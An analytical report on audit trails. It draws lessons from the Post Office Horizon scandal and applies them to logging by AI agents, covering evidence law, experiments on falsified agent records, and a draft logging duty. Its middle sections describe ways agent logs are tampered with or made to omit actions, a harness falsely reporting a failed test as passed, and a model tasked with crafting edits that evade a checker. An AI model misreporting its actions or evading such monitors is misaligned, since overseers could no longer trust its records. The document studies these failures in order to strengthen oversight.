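Fujitsu had no such report at the time, although the group's other IT suppliers did, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Update on Post Office Limited Horizon Controls and Relationship with Fujitsu* (2024). The paper was written for the audit committee of Royal Mail, then the Post Office's parent company, to explain why the Post Office could rely on Horizon's controls despite the auditors' findings and possible challenges to the system's integrity.

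The next audit found progress but repeated some of the criticism. The Post Office's *Report on Ernst & Young Management Letter* still lists privileged access among the key findings, and it lists shared privileged accounts as a repeat from the year before. The auditors also needed additional tests to cover the full year. Another set of slides from the Post Office reports fewer privileged users than a year earlier.

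Reducing the number of privileged users lowers the risk but doesn't show what the remaining users do. The logs began to record their actions only four years after the 2011 letter. An auditor following up on a finding like this should pick a few privileged sessions and try to reconstruct every change made in them. Otherwise, the auditor could mistake a shorter list of users for a fix.

A review released by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that branch staff, particularly in sub-post offices, often shared accounts and passwords. Even an entry that certainly came from the branch might therefore not show who made it.

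### The presumption that the computer was right

Until Parliament changed the law in 1999, anyone who wanted to use computer evidence in an English criminal trial had to satisfy section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. As the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti summarised the test in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), they had to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it was working properly at all relevant times, and that any faults had not affected its output.

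Parliament repealed section 69 on the advice of the Law Commission. The old test was awkward because computers produce a great deal of evidence that nobody disputes, such as till receipts and phone bills, and the party relying on it may know nothing about the machine. After the repeal, courts applied a common-law presumption. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes it as an assumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

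The prosecution still had to prove guilt, but it had to prove that Horizon worked only if the accused first produced some evidence that it didn't. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that such evidence is unlikely to be available without access to the system. A sub-postmaster would have needed the list of known faults and the full audit data, which Fujitsu held, and a record of what privileged users had done, which didn't exist for most of the period. The Post Office therefore gained from its own supplier's failure to keep a log, and a rule for agents should prevent that outcome.

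Section 69 would have helped the sub-postmasters, because the Post Office would have had to prove that Horizon worked without the defence first having to find a fault. But a court might have accepted a statement from Fujitsu as proof. The High Court found that Fujitsu employees had a standard form of words for statements about audit records, which they used in 2010 and again in the 2019 trial. Relying on such a statement is testing by inquiry, the weakest of the auditor's four kinds of test. A stronger version of section 69 would have required test results and the list of known faults.

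### Reform up to 2026

The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025 and had not published an outcome by September 2026. It wanted any change to cover only evidence generated by software, including AI, according to EWI's *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a notice for expert witnesses. The presumption would still apply to evidence that a device merely captures or records.

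That distinction would be hard to apply to an AI agent. The score that a model gives a job applicant is clearly generated by software, while the harness's log entry for the score looks more like a recording. If courts treated the log as a recording, they would presume it correct even though the harness may have left out a blocked email or a retry. The distinction is also hard to apply to Horizon, which both recorded transactions and calculated the balance that a branch should hold.

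In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69, then withdrew the proposal but still called for a change in the law. A second proposal, in March, would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This answers much of the objection about cost, because a phone bill that nobody disputes would need no proof. By the March debate, the minister had indicated a preference for changing the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, and Chakrabarti withdrew the second proposal too.

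In the March debate, which Parallel Parliament also reproduces, Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, cited a letter from the minister about the rules in other countries. According to the letter, France requires digital evidence to be reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. Arbuthnot argued that criminal justice in these countries had not come to a halt. This fairly answers the most alarming predictions, but a summary of foreign rules doesn't show how strictly courts apply them or what they cost.

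The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. The committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debates. But the committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the draft as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, so the draft would leave the presumption in place. The committee's *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) show that the rules it signed in June were a separate set that did not change the presumption.

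### Controls that would have made a difference

Five controls over Horizon's records would have given courts better evidence. An auditor could have tested for each of them at the time.

| Fault | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|
| An entry by Fujitsu staff could look like the branch's own | A permanent mark on every entry made from outside the branch | Insert a dummy transaction remotely and look for the mark in the extract a court would receive |
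| The privileged-access log showed only logins | A log of every change, with the old and new values, that support staff can't edit | Make ten known changes and look for all ten |
| The sub-postmaster didn't know about a change | A notice to the branch, and a way to dispute the change | Compare the list of changes with the notices |
| The extract left out important fields | The full data for both sides, with an explanation of each field | Ask someone outside Fujitsu to reconstruct a disputed transaction |
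| Horizon recorded events that never happened | Reconciliation with the records of banks, suppliers and other branches | Enter a duplicate delivery and see whether anyone notices |

The first two would have ended the claim that only the branch could have changed its accounts. They might not have explained most of the shortfalls, since bugs could create one without any remote change. Nobody can now count the shortfalls caused by remote changes, because the necessary logs don't exist.

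Reconciliation would probably have exposed more of the false shortfalls where another organisation had a record of the same transaction. It would work for a card withdrawal, which the customer's bank also records, but not for a book of stamps sold for cash. For such sales, the Post Office would have had to find the bug itself or accept that it couldn't prove the loss.

Better records would have helped honest prosecutors too. In May 2024 Parliament quashed the convictions from the Horizon years through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, as Mayer Brown (2025) reports. The government accepted that the Act might also clear some people who had stolen. With reliable logs, courts would have had a better chance of telling the guilty from the innocent.

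### Failures that no logging rule would have cured

Some of the most damaging evidence did exist, but the Post Office did not give it to the people it accused. In 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a bug that had affected dozens of branches. A note of their meeting records that Fujitsu could repair the problem by writing a value into the branches' accounts, and that doing so without telling the branches would have moral implications. The staff preferred a different repair. That October, the Post Office did not disclose the bug at the trial of Seema Misra, a sub-postmaster, who went to prison. In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others, finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate and to disclose evidence properly.

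The Post Office also failed to use records it could have obtained. A duty to store audit data for seven years makes no difference if investigators never ask for the data, or stop investigating once they have a figure for the shortfall.

The Post Office also tended to disbelieve complaints. Pamela Stubbs, one of the sub-postmasters who sued, reported unexplained shortfalls, and the Post Office promised Stubbs's MP a full investigation. According to *Post Office Group Litigation*, an earlier High Court judgment in the same case, the investigation appeared to consist only of Fujitsu's assertion that there was "nothing wrong with the kit". A complete log would have given an investigator something to examine, but the Post Office would still have needed to appoint one who would accept that Horizon could be wrong.

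If every sub-postmaster facing a demand for money had automatically received the branch's full audit data, the defence wouldn't have depended on the Post Office's willingness to examine it. In the March debate, transcribed by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how people can contest a system's output without proper access to the system. One branch's data still wouldn't have shown that other branches had the same bug, so the accused would also have needed the list of known faults.

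The right also has to outlast the system. Capture, the Post Office's accounting software before Horizon, ran from floppy disks. Lord Beamish, another campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the Lords that the Post Office at first said it had no information about Capture, and that campaigners and individuals had to piece together the details. In March 2026, the first appeal against a conviction based on Capture was on its way to the Court of Appeal, but the sub-postmaster had already died.

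A rejected job applicant would face similar obstacles. The EU AI Act's logging articles give authorities, but not the applicant, access to an agent's log. Article 86 gives some people affected by high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the decision, but the company writes that explanation. EU data protection law may entitle the applicant to log entries that contain their personal data, but probably not to the history of changes to the harness or a list of its known faults. The applicant would need that history and list to challenge a claim by the company that the agent never sends a rejection without approval.

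## Experiments on whether an agent's own record can be checked

The sub-postmasters couldn't check Horizon's figures because Fujitsu held almost every record of what the system had done. A harness has similar control over the record of an agent's run. In *Hearsay* (September 2026), Dai and colleagues had agents do small programming tasks, falsified some of the records, and compared three ways of detecting the false ones: a seal such as a hash chain, a careful reader, and a second record kept outside the harness. The seal detected none of them, and readers caught some but also judged genuine records to be false. The second record exposed nearly all the false ones.

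In each of the fourteen tasks, the agent had to repair a fault in a program. The researchers modelled eight of the faults on real incidents and took six from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of faults in open-source software. They ran every task twice in each of five harnesses with Claude Sonnet 5 and did the same with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which gave 140 runs per model. They then repeated the tasks with GPT-5.5 in three of the harnesses, which gave another 84 runs. Each run had a limit of seven minutes.

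The researchers registered their procedures and predictions in advance. Of their 59 predictions for the later experiments, 45 held. They list the ones that failed, so they are less likely to have picked only the results that suited them.

### What sixteen frameworks keep

Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found that none keeps a record an outsider could check. The best three keep an audit log that the software only adds to, and one of those adds a checksum that it computes itself. The other thirteen keep no such log.

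A language model did the reading and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A second vendor's model agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and also found none with such a record. Of the sixteen, human annotators judged only aider, the disputed case. They did so without seeing the models' verdicts and agreed with the first model. When they checked a sample of the first model's verdicts on other questions, their agreement fell just short of the 80% that the researchers had required. The finding that no framework has such a record is still probably right, because a component that keeps a separate record would be hard for two models to overlook.

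The result covers only frameworks with public source code, so it leaves out products such as Claude Code. It also describes only what the software itself provides. The recruitment company's mail gateway already acts as a second writer for emails, but the company may have no second writer for the scores the agent gives to applicants.

Sealing the harness's record does not fill that gap. Aider's hash chains were valid on all 28 false records. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes signing the harness's records of an agent's sessions and tying them to the code the agent produced. Kainan and Hershman work at JFrog, a software company that sells signed records, and they acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't show that the signed statement is true or includes every relevant fact.

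Records can also be wrong without any tampering, as SWE-agent's were in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Of the 365 unaltered records that the researchers compared with an outside record, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. SWE-agent rejects replies that contain several tool calls, so a company could create such gaps in its records just by switching to a model that sends more such replies.

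Commercial products can have similar gaps. In August 2025 a security researcher disclosed that Microsoft 365 Copilot had sometimes used a file without an entry appearing in the customer's audit log. Microsoft fixed the fault but decided not to notify customers.

### How well readers did

The readers were three models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro) and a panel of human volunteers. Each model read the record of one run at a time and answered questions about it.

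An honest record makes it much easier for an investigator to find out what was wrong with a program. Given the record, Claude named the fault in 91% of runs, DeepSeek in 81% and Gemini in 74%. Given only the finished code, none of them named it in more than 17%. Five people reading one record per task named the fault in 11 of the 14 tasks by majority vote.

Readers were much worse at recognising a dishonest record. The researchers took 115 records, made a copy of each with a single alteration, and asked readers whether each version had been altered.

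| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Even Claude's 5% rate of false alarms would cause trouble in practice. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 records are false. At these rates, Claude would flag about 25 of the false records and 48 of the accurate ones, so two out of three flags would be wrong. Gemini would flag about 43 of the false records, but also about 400 accurate ones.

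Omissions were the hardest to notice. The researchers asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether records from aider were faithful accounts of the run. Claude flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek did worse than chance, flagging 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 faithful ones. When the harness had added a sentence instead, Claude flagged all 14 records. DeepSeek flagged 11, which means little because it flagged just as many faithful records.

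The models also overestimated how independent their evidence was. They had to quote the passages that supported their answers and mark which ones rested on something other than the agent's own words. Claude put the share at about 87%, but a program that traced each passage to its author found 69%. The figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. The program was lenient, because it also accepted tool results that the harness itself had saved. If the recruitment company had a model review its agent's log and the review called a finding well supported, an auditor would still have to check who wrote the supporting entries.

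Other readers would presumably do better, since all three models have stronger successors and the volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, not trained auditors. An experienced reader may notice that an added or changed passage doesn't fit the rest of the record. But if a harness leaves out an email and the rest of the record still makes sense, no reader could detect the omission from the record alone.

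### Comparing the record with a second one

Every harness has to call the model and act on the computer, however it keeps its log, so Dai and colleagues placed a second recorder at both points. One part copied every request to the model and every reply. The other listed every process that started and every file that changed. The harness could not write to this second record, which the researchers call a ledger.

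A program then compared the ledger with the harness's record. An item only in the ledger was an omission, and an item only in the record was an addition or a changed passage. For each record format, the researchers wrote a short rule for dividing the record into items. They also listed exemptions, because a harness legitimately writes some text of its own, such as error messages.

| Runs | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged for added or changed text |
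|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Later runs of the other two harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, all five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 of 115 with only the exemptions named in advance |

The last row shows how much depends on the exemptions. Most of the 37 false alarms occurred because the result of the last tool call in a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger has no copy of it to match. The researchers had foreseen this for one format but extended the exemption to two others only after reading the records. Therefore, 1 in 115 is too favourable an estimate of how the program would do on new records.

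The first row is a fairer test because the researchers fixed all the rules and exemptions before the runs began, as they did for the second row. The program raised no false alarms in 140 records. By the sampling formula used for leavers, that is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%, and perhaps somewhat more, since the runs all repeat the same fourteen tasks. The program also flagged all 199 unaltered records that the researchers compared with the ledgers of the wrong runs, so it was not simply too lax to flag anything.

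The check for omissions flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records in the first row. The flags were correct, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from all 15.

A company that reconciles a new kind of log should expect something like the 37 false alarms at first. It will need a trial period to find out which differences are harmless. Somebody independent should approve each exemption, because the program will no longer check for the exempted differences.

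Giving the ledger to the models had much less effect than giving it to the program. When Claude was the agent's model, the rate at which readers named the fault changed by at most two points. The researchers didn't ask the models to use the ledger to look for alterations, so models might do better at that. Still, a short script that compares two lists costs less to run than a model and gives the same answer each time.

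The researchers also gave a model all the rules and asked it to add false passages that the program would miss. The model found one weakness, which they fixed by changing one line. The next 50 attempts all failed. But the stricter program wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness, while the original had flagged none.

### What the second record depends on

These were seven-minute programming jobs inside a sandbox, a closed environment where the researchers controlled every connection. In the runs with GPT-5.5, the harness's only route to the outside was through the logging software. The recruitment agent, however, runs for months and uses services that several companies control. An email that bypassed the gateway would be missing from both records, so the daily comparison would find no difference. A company therefore has to block the other routes, or at least test whether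 the agent can use them.

The method also assumes that whoever runs the ledger is honest, but in a company that may be the organisation whose conduct is in dispute. As a partial remedy, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model vendor's own copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. An auditor could make the same check if the vendor still has the data and the company agrees.

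A copy of the conversation with the model shows only what the harness reported to the model. In one experiment, the harness reported a failed test as passed, both to the model and in its own record. The part of the ledger that copied model traffic contained the same false result, and a model that read this part accepted the result as true. The part that recorded activity on the computer showed that the test had failed. It revealed the false report in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, and flagged none of the 14 honest runs.

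For the recruitment agent, the vendor's copies therefore can't replace the gateway's list. If the harness reported to the model that an email had bounced when the gateway had delivered it, the vendor's copy would accurately reproduce that false report.

### Five questions for one action

A company also has to decide what an auditor should be able to find out from its records. The April 2026 paper by Nian and colleagues that described the blocked email and its missing approval divides this into five dimensions. The right-hand column applies them to the recruitment agent.

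| Dimension | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a database query but not whose name the agent looked up |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits the draft that the filter blocked |
| Policy checkability | Can an auditor decide whether the agent kept a rule? | The log shows who approved an email but not when |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names svc-recruiting, an account that two agents and an engineer share |
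| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | An administrator can edit entries without leaving a trace |

Each dimension has its own measures, and a company sets a minimum for each. One measure of action recoverability is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. To calculate it, the auditor needs to know how many relevant actions there were. If the log has 119 entries, the auditor can put the share at 119/120 only if somebody else has counted 120 emails. The five dimensions don't include a second writer, but nobody can verify the first dimension, action recoverability, without an independent count or something equivalent.

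Their result is that if any one field required by a rule is missing from the log entries for every step that could help to decide whether a run complied, the verdict from that log is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate".

For instance, if the log never records when recruiters approved emails, an auditor can't tell from the log whether each email was approved before it was sent, though the approval software may have recorded the times.

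Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep result, but it is useful in practice. An auditor can apply it before the agent has done anything, by comparing the wording of a rule with the list of fields in the log. This tests design effectiveness with little effort.

Better records need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues found that checking actions before execution and keeping tamper-evident records of them added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Users would hardly notice this because a model often takes seconds to reply, although a median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. An entry written before an action survives if the harness crashes halfway through. But it shows only that the agent was about to act, so the harness has to write a second entry with the result.

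### Three verdicts on a claim about many actions

Companies usually claim that a person approves every email or that the system logs every action, and rarely make claims about a single email. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) extends the April paper to these broader claims. The two papers share several authors.

Before anyone reads a record, the company and the auditor must settle which version of which policy applies, which actions and dates the claim covers, which records would decide the claim and who writes them, and how the auditor will reach a verdict. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails at this stage. A claim that every action met a policy has three possible verdicts.

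- Supported: the evidence shows that the records captured every action and that each one met the policy.
- Contradicted: the records establish at least one violation. If the violation is that something is missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the period.
- Undecidable: anything else, in which case the auditor names the record that is missing.

Zhao and colleagues give an invented example in which a firm states that "a person approves every external email" that its document agent sends. The audit narrows this claim to emails with attachments sent outside the firm in March. Each email must be covered by a permission that names the recipient and the attachment, and a person must have approved that permission beforehand on a separate authorisation server. An auditor could use three records to decide the claim: the agent's log, the server's log of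 permissions, and the mail gateway's list of deliveries.

| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Only the settings, which include an approval step | Undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
| All three records agree on one email's recipient and attachment | That email met the policy, but the claim covers every other email too |
| The gateway delivered an email that a user had confirmed in the agent's chat window, and the server's complete log has no permission for it | Contradicted |
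| The agent's log names no permission for an email, and the server has lost its log for that hour | Undecidable for that email |
| The agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the gateway lists four | Undecidable for the fourth, because a person may have used the agent's account |

The third row shows how much the result depends on the wording of the rewritten claim. Somebody clicked to confirm that email, so the firm's original claim may well have been true of it. The email violates the policy because the policy accepts only approvals on the server, which is sensible, since the agent's own software wrote the record of the click. But rewriting a claim can make it much easier or harder to satisfy, and this rewrite also leaves out every email without an attachment. An auditor should publish the original and rewritten claims together.

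The fourth row differs from the PCAOB's sampling standard, under which an item that the auditor can't test ordinarily counts as a deviation, because the two rules have different purposes. Zhao and colleagues test whether the agent broke the approval policy, and a lost log doesn't prove that it did. The PCAOB's rule is for deciding whether the auditor can rely on a control, which isn't possible if the control left no evidence. Zhao and colleagues also report the lost log separately as a failure of record-keeping. A law on logging should do the same and treat the loss itself as a breach. Otherwise, a company could avoid any finding by losing the log that showed a violation.

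### Why a company's own log can't prove full compliance

Zhao and colleagues prove that records written only by the audited party cannot support a claim that every action complied. They do this by comparing two possible versions of what happened in March.

1. In the first, the agent sends two emails, both with approval, and logs them.
2. In the second, it sends the same two emails and a third without approval, which it leaves out of the log.
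3. The log is identical in both, so an auditor who reads nothing else must give both the same verdict.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.
5. The only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable".

Signing the log makes no difference, because the third email changes none of the entries that the agent signs. The proof applies whenever a violation could have happened without changing any independent record. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar result for approvals. If the only evidence that a person approved an action comes from the audited party, the auditor can't rule out that nobody approved it.

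An auditor needs far less evidence to contradict a claim about thousands of emails than to confirm it. One email is enough if it appears in the gateway's list, the auditor knows that the agent sent it, and a complete log of permissions contains none for it.

An auditor might object that nobody needs certainty about every email, and that audits always tolerate some deviations. Relaxing the standard doesn't help, though. Suppose the log contains n emails, all with approval, and omits k emails without it. The true rate of compliance is

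n / (n + k)

The log doesn't limit k, so the rate could be 99% or 9%. Suppose the gateway counted 120 emails and the auditor has matched each of the 119 entries to a different one. Then k is 1, and at least 119 of the 120 emails, or 99.2%, had approval. The auditor needs only a trustworthy count and a way to match entries to the counted emails, not a second copy of every applicant's data.

The independent evidence can also be something other than a list of actions. For example, the auditor could rule out the second version of March by establishing that the harness blocks every unapproved email, that no email can bypass the harness, and that people outside the team control all changes to it.

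### Do the assumptions hold?

The proof rests on a simplified model of a company in which the agent and its team may leave actions out of their log but never record one that didn't happen. Real systems can make false entries, as Horizon did at Dalmellington when it recorded one delivery of cash four times. Allowing false entries gives the auditor even less reason to accept the company's log, so the proof that the log can't show full compliance still stands. But false entries also make the log weaker evidence that a rule was broken. If the only evidence of an unapproved email is an entry in the agent's log, that entry may come from a software fault, and the auditor should look for the email at the gateway before accusing anyone.

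Independent writers, by contrast, are always accurate in the model, and the audited party can't alter their records. Real writers make mistakes. In the email case, the server recorded an approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway recorded the delivery at 10:02:15. If the server's clock was five seconds slow, the approval came after the email. The firm's IT department also supplies the gateway's list, so it is independent of the agent's team but not of the firm. An auditor investigating the firm's management would want a copy from somebody else, such as the recipients' mail providers.

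In the model, an approval recorded for a signed-in account also counts as the act of the account's owner, though someone else may have used the account. Branch staff at the Post Office often shared passwords, and a recruiter in a hurry might leave a screen unlocked. Neither kind of record shows whether the person understood what they approved, which Zhao and colleagues say no log can show.

Nobody has tested the method on a working agent. Zhao and colleagues suggest planting known violations, removing some of the records, and counting how often auditors reach the correct verdict. Researchers could also measure how many of the claims that companies now make about their agents are undecidable. If most are, which seems likely given the records the sixteen frameworks keep, the method will at first be more useful for deciding what to record than for judging who complied.

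### Developers' records of their own models' misbehaviour

The same problem arises with AI developers' own records. Developers track cases in which their models deceive users or evade restrictions, and outsiders who want to know how dangerous the models are have to rely largely on those accounts.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had more access than the public when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they relied solely on Anthropic's own internal risk report from August 2026. Anthropic could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback and say these didn't affect their conclusions.

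Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic engaged them before publishing an update on its work with independent evaluators, and they did not have the level of access that the update describes. They expect different terms for future reviews.

Auditors would call reading such a report inspection of a document that the audited party wrote. METR has also published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the danger that people lose control of advanced AI. That information would be more credible if outsiders had tested whether the developer's record of misbehaviour leaves incidents out.

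One way to run such a test comes from biology, where researchers estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. Suppose a developer has recorded 40 incidents in a set of agent runs. Outside investigators search the same runs without seeing the developer's list and find 30, of which 12 are on it. The developer therefore caught 12 of the 30 incidents that the outsiders found, or 40%. If it caught the same share of all incidents, the total is about

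40 / 0.4 = 100

and its record lacks 60 of them. The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. If both use similar monitoring software, they will tend to find the same obvious cases and miss the same subtle ones, and the true total will be higher than 100. The outsiders would also need a complete list of the runs to search, and the developer's billing or computing records would be a better source for it than the team that handles incidents.

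## A worked obligation and test plan for one agent

Ten clauses would be enough to give the recruitment agent a logging duty that an auditor can test. The wording below is illustrative, not existing law. It assumes that the company built the agent itself, operates in the EU, and has extended its mail gateway to cover all the agent's tools, so that every database query, stored score and email passes through the gateway. The IT department, which doesn't run the agent, keeps the gateway's list of actions.

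| Clause | Wording | Failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Events | The company shall record every action that the agent takes or attempts through a tool, including blocked attempts, retries and requests to another firm's agent. It shall also record every approval or refusal by a person. | The log that omitted a blocked email and its retry |
| 2. Fields | Each entry shall contain the fields in the schedule, including the recipient and every other argument that determines what the action does. | The Lepton extract, which made an automatic reversal look like the branch's own |
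| 3. Second writer | For each type of action, the company shall name a component that keeps its own record, which neither the agent nor the team running it can change. The agent shall have no other route for that action. If no such component exists, the agent shall not take actions of that type that affect an applicant. | Aider's hash chain, which was valid on 28 false records |
| 4. Access | Nobody who develops or operates the agent shall be able to change either record or use the agent's account. Administrators of the records shall not be able to edit the log of their own changes. | Fujitsu's log of privileged access, which for years showed only logins and logouts |
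| 5. Reconciliation | Every working day, someone outside the team running the agent shall match the two records entry by entry, in both directions. That person shall investigate every difference within five working days. | The cash delivery that Horizon recorded four times |
| 6. Changes | Before anyone changes the model, prompt, tools, harness or logging settings, a second person shall approve the change. The company shall keep the old and new settings and give each configuration a number that appears in every entry. | Laboratories that switched off their audit trails |
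| 7. Retention | The company shall keep both records and the history of configurations for 24 months, and the content they refer to for 12. Both periods start when the company gives the applicant its final decision or, if there is none, when it closes the vacancy. If a dispute begins, the company shall keep everything relevant until it ends. | US agencies that had to store almost every log for the same long period; the Post Office's missing information on Capture |
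| 8. Disclosure | The company shall give a supervisory authority the records it requests within five working days. Within a month of a request, it shall give an applicant the entries about their application, an explanation of each field and a list of the agent's known faults. | Sub-postmasters tried without the list of Horizon's bugs |
| 9. Tests | Each month, an independent tester shall submit test applications without notice. Twice a year, the tester shall request the full records of past applications chosen at random. | The 16 drug codes that eClinicalWorks allegedly typed in to pass a test |
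| 10. Missing records | A missing entry is a breach, whatever the agent did. In a civil dispute about the missing action, the company shall have to prove that the action complied with its policy. If more than two actions in a month, and more than 1 in 10,000, lack an entry, the company shall report this to the authority. | The presumption that Horizon worked |

### The fields, compared with current drafts

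The schedule to clause 2 lists the fields of entry 41 and three more: a configuration number, the identity of the program that contacted the gateway, and a fingerprint of the draft that the recruiter approved. Without that fingerprint, m.ortiz's approval at 09:40:52 could have been for an earlier draft with different wording.

The two existing lists cover only part of this. One is in AIMS, the AI Identity Management System, a draft on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permissions. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) was the original version, and a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force has since adopted it. The July text (IETF, 2026) sets a minimum of seven fields. The other list is AU-3, the control on log content in NIST's SP 800-53. It requires six facts about each event: its type, time, place, source and outcome,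 and the identity of everyone and everything involved (reproduced in Tarleton State University's *AU-3*).

| Field in the schedule | AIMS minimum | NIST AU-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity | Yes | Yes |
| Person the agent acts for | Yes, if there is one | Yes, if associated with the event |
| Tool, kind of action and time | Yes | Yes |
| Recipient and other arguments | No | Partly |
| Identifier that links the records | Yes | No |
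| Result | Only whether the system authorised the action | Yes |
| Approval, tied to the approved text | No | No |
| Configuration number | No | No |

The missing recipient is the most serious gap in AIMS. An entry could show that svc-recruiting asked to send an email and had permission to, without showing who received it. Zhao and colleagues note that the 2026 advice on tool misuse from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, asks companies to log a tool call's arguments, which would include the recipient. AU-3 comes closer than AIMS to covering recipients, because the discussion of the control, which STIGViewer reproduces, mentions destination addresses. But an entry could satisfy AU-3 and still omit an email's text or a changed score.

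Zhao and colleagues cite a later version of AIMS under which a click in the agent's own chat window doesn't by itself count as authorisation. They suggest a further profile that ties each approval to exact arguments. Munoz (2026), in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, proposes a similar signed record that commits to the exact bytes of the authorised request and is paired with a record of the request the agent sent. Munoz works for a vendor, and the proposal has no official standing, but the idea is sound, because if the agent changed one word after the approval, the fingerprints of the two requests would differ.

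AIMS is a technical standard for agents of every kind, so it understandably leaves the retention period, the policy and the criteria for compliance to each organisation. A company whose security policy allowed it to delete logs after a week could do so and still conform.

NIST's work on agents has not yet produced a list of fields. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how agents could log their actions and intent verifiably. The NCCoE, the NIST centre running the project, has released a summary of the replies, and a project description is still to come (*Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). The planned SP 800-53 overlays are not much further along. NIST has renamed that project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, which in October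 still listed agents as a proposed use and offered an outline only for predictive AI.

*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists log fields for the EU AI Act, including the system's identifier, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator and any risk flags. It also sorts logging faults into five types: missing kinds of event, missing fields, retention under six months, manual or partial capture, and no link to the system's version. Its software looks for these faults in companies' answers to questionnaires, so it tests only by inquiry. It correctly identified every retention period that was too short, because it only had to compare the stated period with six months.

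The schedule doesn't require the company to record the model's stated reason for a decision. The company may store one with the other content, marked as written by the model.

### Changes to the agent

A configuration number identifies one exact combination of model, prompt, tools, harness and logging settings. Most of these are files on the company's servers, so a script can compute their fingerprint every night and compare it with the approved one.

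The vendor controls the model, so the company can't fingerprint it. The log format that Kainan and Hershman propose has separate fields for the model the harness requested and the model that answered, which would reveal a substitution if the vendor reports it. Both fields are optional, but the schedule should make them compulsory. If the vendor doesn't report the version, the company could have the agent score the same 50 invented applications every night and investigate any jump in the scores. This would catch large changes but probably miss small ones.

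Requiring approval before every change should not be dangerous in an emergency, because nobody needs approval to stop the agent and rejection emails can wait until morning. The clause would need an exception for an agent that dispatches ambulances.

### Choosing the second writer

The gateway can record only what reaches it. If the filter that blocks drafts mentioning an applicant's health runs inside the harness, a blocked draft never reaches the gateway, and nobody can reconcile it. In the example, the company therefore moves the filter into the gateway, which then records every blocked attempt.

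Other actions may not pass through a gateway. The agent might write a file on the harness's server, or use a web search that the model's vendor runs. The company could capture the file write by recording activity on the computer from outside the harness, as Dai and colleagues did. It could use the vendor's usage records for the search if they list each one. Clause 3 forbids any remaining type of action if it affects an applicant, which makes the agent less useful.

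A more basic weakness is that the same company runs both writers, so a director could order the IT department and the recruitment team to delete the same entry. One remedy is to send a fingerprint of the gateway's list to an outsider every night. This exposes later edits but not actions that the gateway was configured not to record, so the test applications under clause 9 must also produce evidence outside the company. Complete protection is probably impossible. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) have independent services record what they observe, but acknowledge that this design doesn't protect against collusion among everyone involved.

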